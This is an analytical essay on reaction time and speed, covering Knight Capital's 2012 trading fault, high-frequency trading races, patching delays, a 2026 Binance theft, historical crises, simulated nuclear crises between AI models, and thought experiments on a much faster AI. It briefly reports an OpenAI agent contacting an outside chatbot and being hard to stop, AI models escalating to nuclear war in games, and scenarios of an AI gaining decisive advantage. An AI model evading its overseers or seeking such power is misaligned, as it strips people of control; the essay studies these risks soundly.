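Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code split a customer's order into many small ones. It used to stop when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and didn't retest the rest.

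Between 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server sent out orders without stopping. Senior staff soon saw a large holding building up in one account but could not tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged because there were so many trades. Technicians looked for the cause while the system was still running. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to send out orders without stopping too.

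Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, it had made 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. It held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm the following July.

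Knight's staff had 89 minutes of warning before the market opened, so slow reactions were only part of the problem. The firm also had no rule on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to diagnose the fault first. Knight had given the account a $2 million limit but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the positions' average rate of growth, the account would have passed that limit in about one second, and a simple automatic check could then have blocked further orders.

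### The race for microseconds

High-speed trading firms spend heavily to be a few microseconds faster than one another. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argue that the design of stock exchanges makes this race unavoidable.

Suppose a firm offers to sell shares at £10.00, and a price change in another market shows that they are now worth £10.01. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer while nine rivals send messages to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so if all ten firms are equally fast, a rival's message arrives first nine times out of ten. Firms that offer to trade expect these losses and cover them by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which costs ordinary investors money.

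Budish and his co-authors tested the idea on the E-mini and a fund traded in New York that tracks the same index. When the price of one moves, the other briefly lags behind, and a fast trader can profit from the difference. Such an opportunity typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the average profit per opportunity barely changed. Everyone had become faster, so the profit still went to whoever was slightly ahead. This is good evidence for Arbital's view that relative speed is what counts. Kirilenko and colleagues found a related pattern in the E-mini, where the price tended to rise in the second after high-speed firms bought more than they sold.

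Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, so the researchers obtained the London Stock Exchange's record of all messages over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

Each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted five to ten microseconds. They accounted for about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms had more than 80% of the wins and losses.

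The average race was worth only about half of the smallest permitted price change. Together, races cost investors about 0.005% of what they traded, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. The estimate for all the world's stock markets is around $5 billion a year, but it extrapolates from one exchange, so the true total could be much higher or lower.

### Pauses and speed bumps

After the flash crash, American regulators and exchanges added automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers, and revised the ones they had.

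| Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|
| One share's price stays outside its permitted range for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for 5 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 7% in a day | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 13% | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% | All share trading stops for the day |

The figures for single shares come from a presentation at the Jacobs Levy Center (2023) and those for the whole market from IT Brew (2025). The 15 seconds give computers time to correct a brief shortage of buyers or sellers. The five minutes are for larger moves, when people may need to check for real news.

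Circuit breakers can trigger late if their data are out of date. On 9 March 2020 share prices were already down more than 7% when the market opened, but trading went on for 4 minutes and 13 seconds before it halted. IEX, an American stock exchange, traced the delay to the official index, which used the previous closing price of any share that had not yet traded that day. With up-to-date prices, the halt would have come within about a second.

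A pause on only one exchange can also push trading elsewhere. On the day of the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while its competitors carried on. Some market participants told regulators that this made prices fall further, because orders went to exchanges with fewer buyers. Others thought the slowdown had helped. CME Group has since argued for the same rules on every exchange.

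Speed bumps address races between fast traders rather than crashes. IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, delaying them by 350 microseconds. The delay works because it lets the exchange's own computer update the price of certain orders before a fast trader can take advantage of an old price. If everything were delayed equally, orders would arrive in the same sequence and the fastest firm would still win. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose a more thorough change, in which exchanges would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them in a single auction. A firm a few microseconds ahead would then gain almost nothing and would have to offer a better price to win.

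Of these delays, only the longer halts give a person time to think. A speed bump takes away the reward for being first, which may be easier than slowing the machines to human speed.

### Why the fastest traders did not take over

High-frequency trading firms are thousands of times faster than any human trader, yet they earn a small share of the profits in finance and do not control the industry. One reason is that the fastest firms compete mostly with each other. When one lays a straighter cable, the others soon lease space on it or build a better link, so no lead lasts long.

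But even a firm with no equally fast rivals would have gained little from this kind of speed, because being faster at a task is worth no more than the task itself. A trader who is first to a stale price can buy only the shares on offer at that price. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* describes the business as one of small profits on each trade. If one firm had won every race in the world, it would have made about $5 billion a year, which is less than many companies make. That figure doesn't account for other firms responding by offering fewer shares or worse prices.

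Fast traders also work on exchanges owned by others, which can disconnect them. The SEC requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders before they reach the market. It punished Knight for not having such controls, even though Knight's mistake hurt Knight itself the most.

Finally, exchanges can undo trades. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, exchanges and the brokers' own regulator cancelled the most extreme flash crash trades after the market closed. They then had hours to identify these trades, which nobody could have done during the crash. But they cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so someone who sold at half the normal price had to accept the loss.

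People can have much longer to react to an event than the event lasts, if someone has the authority to reverse the results. The flash crash lasted 36 minutes and regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation, but they could still change the rules before anything similar happened again.

### Flaws in software, and how long they stay open

Computer networks have no central exchange that can stop everyone for five minutes. When researchers find a security flaw in a program, its maker usually releases a patch, a small update that removes the flaw. Each organization that uses the program must then install the patch before an attacker exploits the flaw.

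Attackers now often exploit a software flaw before a patch is available. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, measures the time from the release of a patch to the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this time averaged 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates an average of −7 days for 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch was released.

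A few very early attacks can make that average misleading. If attackers exploit nine flaws two days after the patch and a tenth 90 days before it, the average is about −7 days, even though defenders had two days to install the patch for nine of the ten. The average also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which have no known attacks. It does show that defenders who wait for a patch will sometimes be too late, however quickly they install it.

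Organizations take much longer than two days to patch known flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, the telecommunications company Verizon found in its 2026 report on data breaches that organizations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw on this list. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives the previous figure as 32 days. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says that the security company Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for these figures. Qualys sells software for managing such flaws, so it gains if customers think they are falling behind.

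The workload grew as well. The median organization had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Multiplying flaws by days gives roughly 352 days of exposure in 2024 and 688 in 2025, nearly twice as much, though medians do not multiply exactly. Queueing theory predicts this pattern when more work reaches staff who are already busy, so it need not mean that anyone became less careful.

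A computer can install a patch in minutes, so most of the 43 days must go on other things, such as finding every affected machine, testing that the patch breaks nothing else, and waiting for a time when the system can be switched off. A hospital, for example, cannot restart its patient records system in the middle of a busy afternoon. Faster typing or reading would not help much with any of this, though software that tested patches automatically might.

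### What AI does for attackers and defenders

When Verizon announced its report, it said AI was shrinking the time available for defence "from months to mere hours". AI may well be doing so now, but it cannot explain most of the change in Mandiant's figures, because the average had already fallen from 63 days to −1 by 2024, before AI agents could do much of this work unaided.

A simple calculation suggests that attackers will gain less and less from further speed. If they take 30 days to exploit a published flaw and an organization takes 43 days to patch it, the organization is exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one hour, the organization is exposed for almost all 43 days. Making the attackers another hundred times faster would then add less than an hour of exposure, while halving the patching time would remove about three weeks.

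Whether AI will help them do it is unclear. Anthropic found with Mythos Preview that AI can find flaws faster than people repair them. According to the Center for Internet Security, a growing backlog of reports has led to the closure of some programs that reward people for finding flaws, including the one run by cURL, a widely used data transfer tool.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviewed nine arguments that computer networks favour attackers and nine that they favour defenders, and asked how better AI would affect each. Defenders have more bureaucracy than attackers and must keep their systems running reliably, but attacks take time, and defenders can watch their own networks. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, with no single overall answer. He calls his assessments preliminary, and they rest more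 on reasoning than on data.

Defenders have become faster at detecting intruders. SecurityWeek reports that in 2015 the intruders Mandiant investigated had typically been inside a network for 146 days before anyone noticed. This fell to 10 days by 2023, then rose to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to long-term spying and to North Koreans who had been hired as remote IT workers. These figures cover only intrusions that someone eventually discovered.

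Attackers' goals affect how fast they move, which helps explain how Mandiant could report both the 14-day figure and its finding that one group of attackers sometimes passes its access to a second group in under 30 seconds. Criminals who plan to demand a ransom hurry because they will reveal themselves anyway. Spies want to stay, and moving fast would only raise their risk of discovery.

### The Binance theft

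In the largest theft of 2026, hackers stole cryptocurrency from Binance, an exchange where people trade it, on 29 October. The theft involved months of patient work and a few hours of very fast action. Binance (2026) has published a first account, which outside security firms have not yet reviewed.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Hackers get into one engineer's computer. Binance notices, replaces the machine and changes the passwords, but the hackers have learned who works on its systems |
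| September | Someone posing as an employer invites a second engineer to job interviews |
| 29 October, 20:05 | The first unauthorized transfers begin |
| 20:09 | Five accounts have sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP |
| Soon afterwards | An internal alert reports large transfers, and Binance suspends withdrawals |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorized transfer goes through |
| 30 October, 00:10 | Binance cancels the permissions the hackers had been using |

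The hackers took about $6.34 billion. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted $2.85 billion (45%) of it. The FBI blamed North Korea (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance*). Binance restored withdrawals four weeks after the theft (EconoTimes, 2026, *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident*).

The transfers took under four hours of an operation that lasted at least four months, so an AI that carried them out in one minute would have shortened the operation by less than 0.2%. Much of the preparation also depended on other people's time. The hackers had to wait for an engineer to answer a message and attend two interviews, and a faster computer could not have made him available sooner.

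Speed still mattered. Binance's time to react began when it could see that something was wrong, and most of that time fell within those four hours. If the transfers had all gone through in a minute, Binance could not have suspended anything in time, and its partners would have had less chance to freeze the money before it moved on. An attacker's months of preparation give others time to respond only if they can detect the preparation, and here some of it was detected. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts during 2026, and it caught the June intrusion, so it had real chances to prevent the theft before October.

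Binance says the hackers compromised one of its own AI tools, among other things. It does not say how much time the tool saved them, so the theft is poor evidence about AI and speed. The case of the OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot is more direct evidence. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the agent after a person began reviewing the case.

Binance and Knight both learned early that something was badly wrong but took far longer to stop it. Knight's technicians made the fault worse. Binance found that suspending withdrawals did not cancel the hackers' permissions, so it had to devise a special procedure to do that. A shutdown procedure prepared and tested beforehand might have saved these organizations hours, whereas better detection would have saved them minutes.

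### Fast tools and slow strategy

Lohn also considers 48 propositions about conflict between states on computer networks, compiled by Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog. According to two of the propositions, such conflict moves at network speed in individual engagements but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. A program can copy a file in a second, but a government first has to decide which network to enter and why, find a way in, and weigh what the other side might do if it finds out. Some of these steps need the consent of ministers or generals, who have limited time.

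The theft from Binance fits this description, as do spies who stay hidden for years. It is less certain that strategy must remain slow. AI could already shorten the research needed to choose a target, and a government that feared losing its access might give its officers, or its software, advance permission to attack. Advance permission is also what lets the Federal Reserve act over a weekend. In a conflict, it would also remove a chance for someone to decide against the attack.

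### How these systems differ from a general AI

Trading programs and hacking tools can do only a few things, but they do them fast. The program that sold 75,000 contracts ignored the price because nobody had programmed it to consider it. Knight's server could not hide what it was doing, move to another computer or argue for staying switched on. It still ran for 45 minutes, even though its owners wanted to stop it and had physical control of the machines. A more capable system that expected to be stopped could be harder to deal with, but we can't tell from either case how much harder.

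The safeguards also depend on the setting. A stock exchange can halt all trading at once, cancel a sale and make the rules for the next day, and a cryptocurrency company can sometimes freeze stolen money. Nobody has such authority over rival governments, whose leaders may have only minutes to judge a warning of nuclear attack.

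## Wars, arms races and simulated crises as tests of whether rivals need time to react

Only other governments can stop a government that tries to dominate them. Power may stay divided partly because those governments can see such a bid and counter it before it succeeds. If so, rivals should usually succeed in countering it when they have plenty of time, and fail more often when they have very little. But rivals have failed even when they had generations to respond. There is less evidence about rivals with little time, and it comes mostly from single crises.

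### Balance-of-power theory and its record

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state becomes strong enough to threaten the rest, the others will check it by forming alliances, building up their own forces or copying whatever made it strong. Hegemony, meaning one state's control over the foreign policy of others, should therefore be rare and brief. Kenneth Waltz, a leading advocate of the theory, wrote that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate".

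Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, so European history cannot show that the theory holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), a book from the same project, examine eight cases outside modern Europe, including Assyria, ancient India and China, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. One state repeatedly came to dominate. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009), a review of four books on the subject, also rejects the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics.

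In the 350s BCE, the Chinese kingdom of Qin began the reforms that made it powerful, and it conquered its last rival in 221 BCE. Other kingdoms had combined successfully against two earlier contenders, Wei and Qi, but their alliances against Qin kept falling apart for more than a century, so lack of time does not explain why they failed.

Kaufman and colleagues list several reasons a response can be slow or weak. Each state would like its neighbours to do the resisting. Rulers may not know which rising power is the real danger, and opposing one may help another. A conqueror can buy off members of a coalition one at a time. Reforms that would strengthen a threatened state often hurt powerful people inside it, who resist them.

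In their account, speed also helps the conqueror, because rulers who can move people and messages faster can control more territory. Similarly, faster managers raise the limit on firm size in Van Zandt's model. Better communication may therefore help an empire grow as much as it helps its rivals respond.

The results are weaker evidence about total domination, because Kaufman and colleagues class a system as hierarchical when one state dominates most of it. The Roman Empire qualifies even though the Parthian Empire remained independent on Rome's eastern border. A decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense would have to be enough to dominate Parthia too.

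### Why governments respond late

Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, uses "underbalancing" for cases in which states overlook a dangerous threat, decide not to react, or react weakly. He argues that divided states are the most likely to do this. E-International Relations' *Unanswered Threats*, a review of his later book on the subject, lists four domestic causes: leaders disagree about the threat or the remedy, they belong to hostile factions, society is divided, or the government is too weak to risk demanding sacrifices.

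France in the 1930s had most of these problems. Some of its leaders thought Hitler was bluffing. Others believed only the threat of war would stop him, and a third group was willing to let him take eastern Europe in return for peace in the west. In Britain, leaders put social stability ahead of rearmament, and voters hit by the Depression wanted money spent on social programmes.

Faster analysis would have done little to shorten most of this delay. Ministers could have had better estimates of German aircraft production, but they would still have had to decide whether to cut pensions to pay for fighters. The delay resembles the one at Presidential, the computer firm that waited for every executive to agree.

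Hindsight also makes Schweller's cases look clearer than they were. His definition requires a "dangerous and unappeasable aggressor", and in 1935 nobody could be sure that Hitler was one. A government that armed against every possible aggressor would waste a lot of money and might frighten its neighbours into arming too.

A late response can still succeed. Brazil and Argentina did little to contain Paraguay before it attacked them in 1864 and 1865. They then allied with Uruguay and won, although the war lasted until 1870. They were large enough to recover from a bad start, which a small neighbour would not have had time to do.

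### Why a rapid shift in power is more dangerous

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer. Fearon asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that they cannot trust each other to keep the deal. Powell (2006) shows that this problem worsens when power shifts quickly.

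Suppose two states share a benefit worth 1 each year. State A is rising and state B is declining, so A's chance of winning a war increases from p₁ this year to p₂ from next year on. War costs the two sides c_A and c_B, and the winner takes the whole benefit. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is how much each side values next year compared with this one. All the amounts below are yearly averages.

If B fights now, it can expect 1 − p₁ − c_B. If it waits, the most A can offer is the whole benefit this year. From next year A could get p₂ − c_A by fighting, so it will not settle for less, which leaves B with at most 1 − p₂ + c_A. A may promise more, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. Weighting this year by 1 − δ and the later years by δ, B does better by fighting now if

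δp₂ − p₁ > c_B + δc_A

With δ at 0.9 and costs of 0.1 each, the right-hand side is 0.19. If A's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 in one year, the left-hand side is 0.33 and B attacks. If it rises only from 0.3 to 0.4, the left-hand side is 0.06 and the condition fails.

But B will also look further ahead and see that more small steps are coming. The table shows the totals over all years for three routes from 0.3 to 0.7.

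| How A's chance of winning rises | Most that B can get by keeping the peace | What B expects from fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| By 0.4 in one year | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| By 0.1 a year for four years | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| By 0.05 a year for eight years | 0.73 | 0.60 |

A slow rise keeps the peace because A can compensate B for several years while A is still weak, whereas a fast rise leaves time to compensate B only once. The same shift in power is therefore more dangerous when it happens faster than the two sides can strike bargains and carry them out. Holding more meetings would not help by itself, because B's compensation would still take years to build up.

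The model assumes that B sees the shift coming. If B does not, it has no reason to attack, and A's speed could lead to dominance instead of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments could easily misjudge who is ahead. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

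#### The advantage of striking first

Fearon also considers weapons that favour whoever attacks first. He compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but who can each safely shoot the other in the back. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1. Either side would win with probability 0.65 by striking first but only 0.35 by striking second, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each side would then need at least 0.55 to prefer peace to a surprise attack, which adds up to 1.1, more than there is to share.

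Fearon doubts that such an extreme case has caused many wars. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often leaves fewer workable settlements, which makes other problems harder to solve. His main historical example is the crisis of July 1914.

### July 1914

After a Bosnian Serb assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, Austria-Hungary took 25 days to send Serbia an ultimatum, then gave it 48 hours to reply. Austrian officials deliberately left other governments very little time to react. They had held the note back until the French president was leaving Russia by ship, so that France and Russia, which were allies, would find it harder to agree on a response.

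Military timetables then shortened the time further. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its army, so each day of Russian preparation left Germany less time to do so. Russia ordered general mobilization on 30 July. The next day Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop, and on 1 August it declared war.

That afternoon a telegram from London raised hopes that Britain might keep France out of the war, and the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of so many men. The head of the army's railway section later insisted that his staff could have done it. Either way, the army had no current plan for fighting Russia alone and no time to write one.

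Fearon gives evidence that people in 1914 didn't believe warnings that arrived in time, so the crisis is a less clear case of armies moving faster than diplomats than these events suggest. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg three days earlier. Germany also pretended to support British mediation, which may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July. Faster telegrams would not have made any of these messages more believable.

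Fearon adds that the advantage of striking first did not worry leaders until late in the crisis, and that they also saw political disadvantages in looking like the aggressor. The timetables therefore explain the last few days better than they explain the crisis as a whole. A slower shift in power also mattered. Moltke had argued since 1912 that war was unavoidable and should come soon, and German planners expected Russia to complete its rearmament by about 1917. In the model, even the four-year shift in the table leads to war if leaders care almost as much about the future as the present, with δ at 0.99 instead of 0.9.

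### France in 1940

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940 and forced France to sign an armistice six weeks later, although the French army had more tanks. A common explanation for the defeat is that French orders were too slow. Maurice Gamelin, the commander-in-chief, worked in a fort outside Paris that had no radio, and relied on telephones and couriers. German tank commanders led from near the front, kept in touch by radio, and could often decide how to carry out a general aim without asking permission.

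The fighting at Sedan shows how much a few hours could matter. German infantry crossed the river Meuse there on 13 May. That afternoon French commanders ordered reserves and tanks forward, but the counter-attack did not begin until the next morning. By then German engineers had finished a bridge and German tanks had crossed. On 19 May the French government replaced Gamelin with Maxime Weygand, who postponed a larger counter-attack while he visited his commanders. German troops reached the English Channel on 20 May, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

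In decision-loop terms, the Germans completed several rounds while the French were still responding to the first. But other causes could also explain the French defeat. Gamelin had sent his best mobile reserve towards the Netherlands, older reservists held much of the line at Sedan, and German aircraft bombed them for hours. The French might have held despite their slow orders if their reserves had been in the right place. Historians cannot measure how much each cause contributed because they have only one campaign to study.

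Germany's high command was slow too. It twice ordered the tanks to stop because it feared a counter-attack, and the second halt helped about 338,000 Allied soldiers escape from Dunkirk.

The quick victory over France also did not make Germany dominant. The Channel protected Britain for a time, and Germany later faced the Soviet Union and the United States as well. That coalition needed five years to win. France had days to react, while its allies had years, so a conqueror has to outpace every rival that could stop it.

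### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Few states have held such a large military lead, yet it did not make the United States dominant. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

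One reason is that the United States had far fewer usable atomic bombs than people assumed. It had about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and a team needed around two days to assemble each one. A few dozen bombs could have killed enormous numbers of people but probably could not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying western Europe. The United States had the technology long before it had the factories, aircraft and trained crews that could have turned its lead into military power.

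The Soviet Union responded as balance-of-power theory predicts, by copying the leader. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave it details of the American design. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the first Soviet test came about four years earlier, in August 1949. An American plane picked up radioactive dust from the test five days later, and President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after the explosion.

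American leaders also chose not to use their lead fully. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, had suggested threatening war to prevent a Soviet bomb. A more ruthless government, or one with several hundred bombs by 1947, might have tried it. The case is good evidence that a long lead in one weapon can fail to bring dominance, but much weaker evidence about a lead in something that would also speed up weapons production, spying and planning.

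### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. At first, he and most of his advisers favoured bombing the sites. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

Kennedy said in December that he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours. The extra days let his staff study new photographs and ask whether an air strike would work. On 21 October, an air force general told him that even a large strike would probably miss some missiles. Kennedy did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba also had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion.

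According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the recorded discussions of Kennedy's committee ran to 260,000 words over 43 hours. The fastest language model in the earlier comparison could write that many words in six minutes. That would not have been enough time to take new photographs of Cuba or for advisers to reconsider overnight.

Kennedy had those days partly because Khrushchev did not know that the Americans had found the missiles. Waiting had a drawback, because Soviet crews kept working, and most of the medium-range missiles were ready to fire by the end of the crisis. Slow communication was itself dangerous. A private letter Khrushchev sent on 26 October took most of a day to reach Washington in full, and the following year the two governments set up a direct link, the "hotline".

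Kennedy's own account is the main evidence that deliberation changed his choice, since nobody can rerun the crisis with a one-day limit. He had reason to present the decision as wise, but the record of what he and his advisers said on the first day supports him. That record makes the crisis the best evidence among the four historical cases that having time to decide is valuable.

#### How far famous cases can go

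All four cases are famous because of how they turned out, and writers often choose 1914 and 1940 because speed seems to have mattered. Bids for dominance that collapsed early and crises that leaders settled quickly and well get less attention. A fairer test would list all such bids, record how long rivals had to respond to each, and only then look at the results. Even that test would miss possible outcomes that have not yet occurred. Payne points out that people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and that no crisis between great powers has yet ended in their use. The crises that leaders survived may therefore make their behavior under pressure look safer than it is.

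### Minutes of warning, and weapons that can wait

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take 15 minutes or less. Officers have to detect the missile, check that it is real and reach the president, who might then have six minutes to decide. An average reader can read about 1,400 words in that time.

False alarms show the danger of reacting before there is time to check. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens displayed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites and needed about six minutes to establish that no attack was under way. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would be much larger and correctly reported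 a malfunction, though he was partly guessing.

Nuclear powers have reduced this pressure mainly by making a quick response unnecessary. If a country has a second-strike force, meaning enough weapons would survive an attack, it can retaliate hours or days later, and the attacker gains little from surprise. Britain has kept at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea since 1969. Each prime minister writes a letter telling the captains what to do if an attack destroys the government, so Britain could respond even if the prime minister were killed. In Fearon's terms, such forces make striking first hardly better than striking second, and make war so destructive that almost any settlement is preferable.

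The protection is incomplete, because Russia and the United States also keep missiles in fixed silos, which an attack could destroy before they are launched. The protection also depends on submarines staying hidden. Rendall and colleagues report fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. Fearon has replied that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues answer that mistaken fears could still make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis.

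They also warn that AI could leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that governments might then let software decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, the "dead hand", to order retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Such a system reduces the pressure to fire on an uncertain warning, since retaliation no longer depends on the leaders surviving, but it also makes it less likely that someone like Petrov will stop a mistaken launch.

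### Simulated nuclear crises between AI models

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, simulated nuclear crises by having three AI models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Their developers have since replaced all three with stronger versions. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

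Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

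Twelve of the games had a deadline, such as a final turn after which the side that was behind would lose. The other nine could run for up to 40 turns. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

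Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It usually held back in games without a deadline, even as it lost territory, but used nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead at turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear attack and won. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice escalated a slightly less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

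The models de-escalated after only 25% of their opponents' nuclear threats and strikes, and none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Chance could explain some of the deadline effect. If deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in games with a deadline about 3% of the time, and this was the most striking of several comparisons. Payne also notes that the games with deadlines used different stories from the others, so differences in the stakes, as well as the time limit, may have changed the models' behaviour. Some scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. A model that then argued for acting before the balance shifted was partly repeating its instructions, so its argument is weak support for Powell's theory.

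Human leaders might behave very differently. Kennedy and Khrushchev feared nuclear war, but a model loses nothing when a simulated city is destroyed, and the games' rules let it win by escalating. Payne treats the games as a way to find out where models' reasoning resembles or differs from people's.

The deadlines also limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think. They made waiting riskier, as a fixed date for losing would, but they did not make either side slow to understand what the other was doing. Because both sides moved once per turn, neither could act twice before the other replied. A direct test of speed would let one side take ten turns for each one its opponent took, and compare the results with games in which both sides move equally often.

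## Thought experiments about an AI that thinks many times faster

No ordinary organization has yet faced, in a war, a market or a simulated crisis, a rival that did all its thinking fifty times faster. Arguments about such a contest therefore rest on thought experiments, which can show what follows from their assumptions but not whether those assumptions are true. Research results from the autumn of 2026 partly test some of these assumptions.

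### The argument that speed could be enough

Nick Bostrom suggested in his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) that human brain power may be the main limit on how fast civilization develops. If so, a faster mind could speed up almost everything.

The 2014 book describes how the world would look to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person. A dropped teacup falls for about half a second, which would seem like well over an hour to such a mind. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, the mind might cope with such slow surroundings by working in a virtual world or through very small machines. It could also use its extra time to design a better mind, so a system whose only initial advantage was speed might later gain others.

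*Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's formula for this process:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort applied / difficulty of further improvement

Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, each improvement increases the effort it can put into the next. Bostrom thought going from human-level AI to superintelligence would more likely take minutes to years than decades. If it took days, governments would have almost no time to react. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* restates the argument of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as a series of premises, the second of which is that some superintelligent system would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

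Katja Grace doubts this part of the book and uses Google to show how weak the feedback can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. The feedback becomes strong only when the AI does a large share of the work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made a similar case in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. A mind a million times faster than a person's would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky suggested that it might get around slow human factories by designing proteins, ordering the DNA for them by email from commercial laboratories, and having someone mix what arrived to form tiny machines that could build better ones. Some laboratories delivered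 within 72 hours, which would be more than 8,000 years to such a mind, so it would have a strong reason to plan for as few deliveries as possible.

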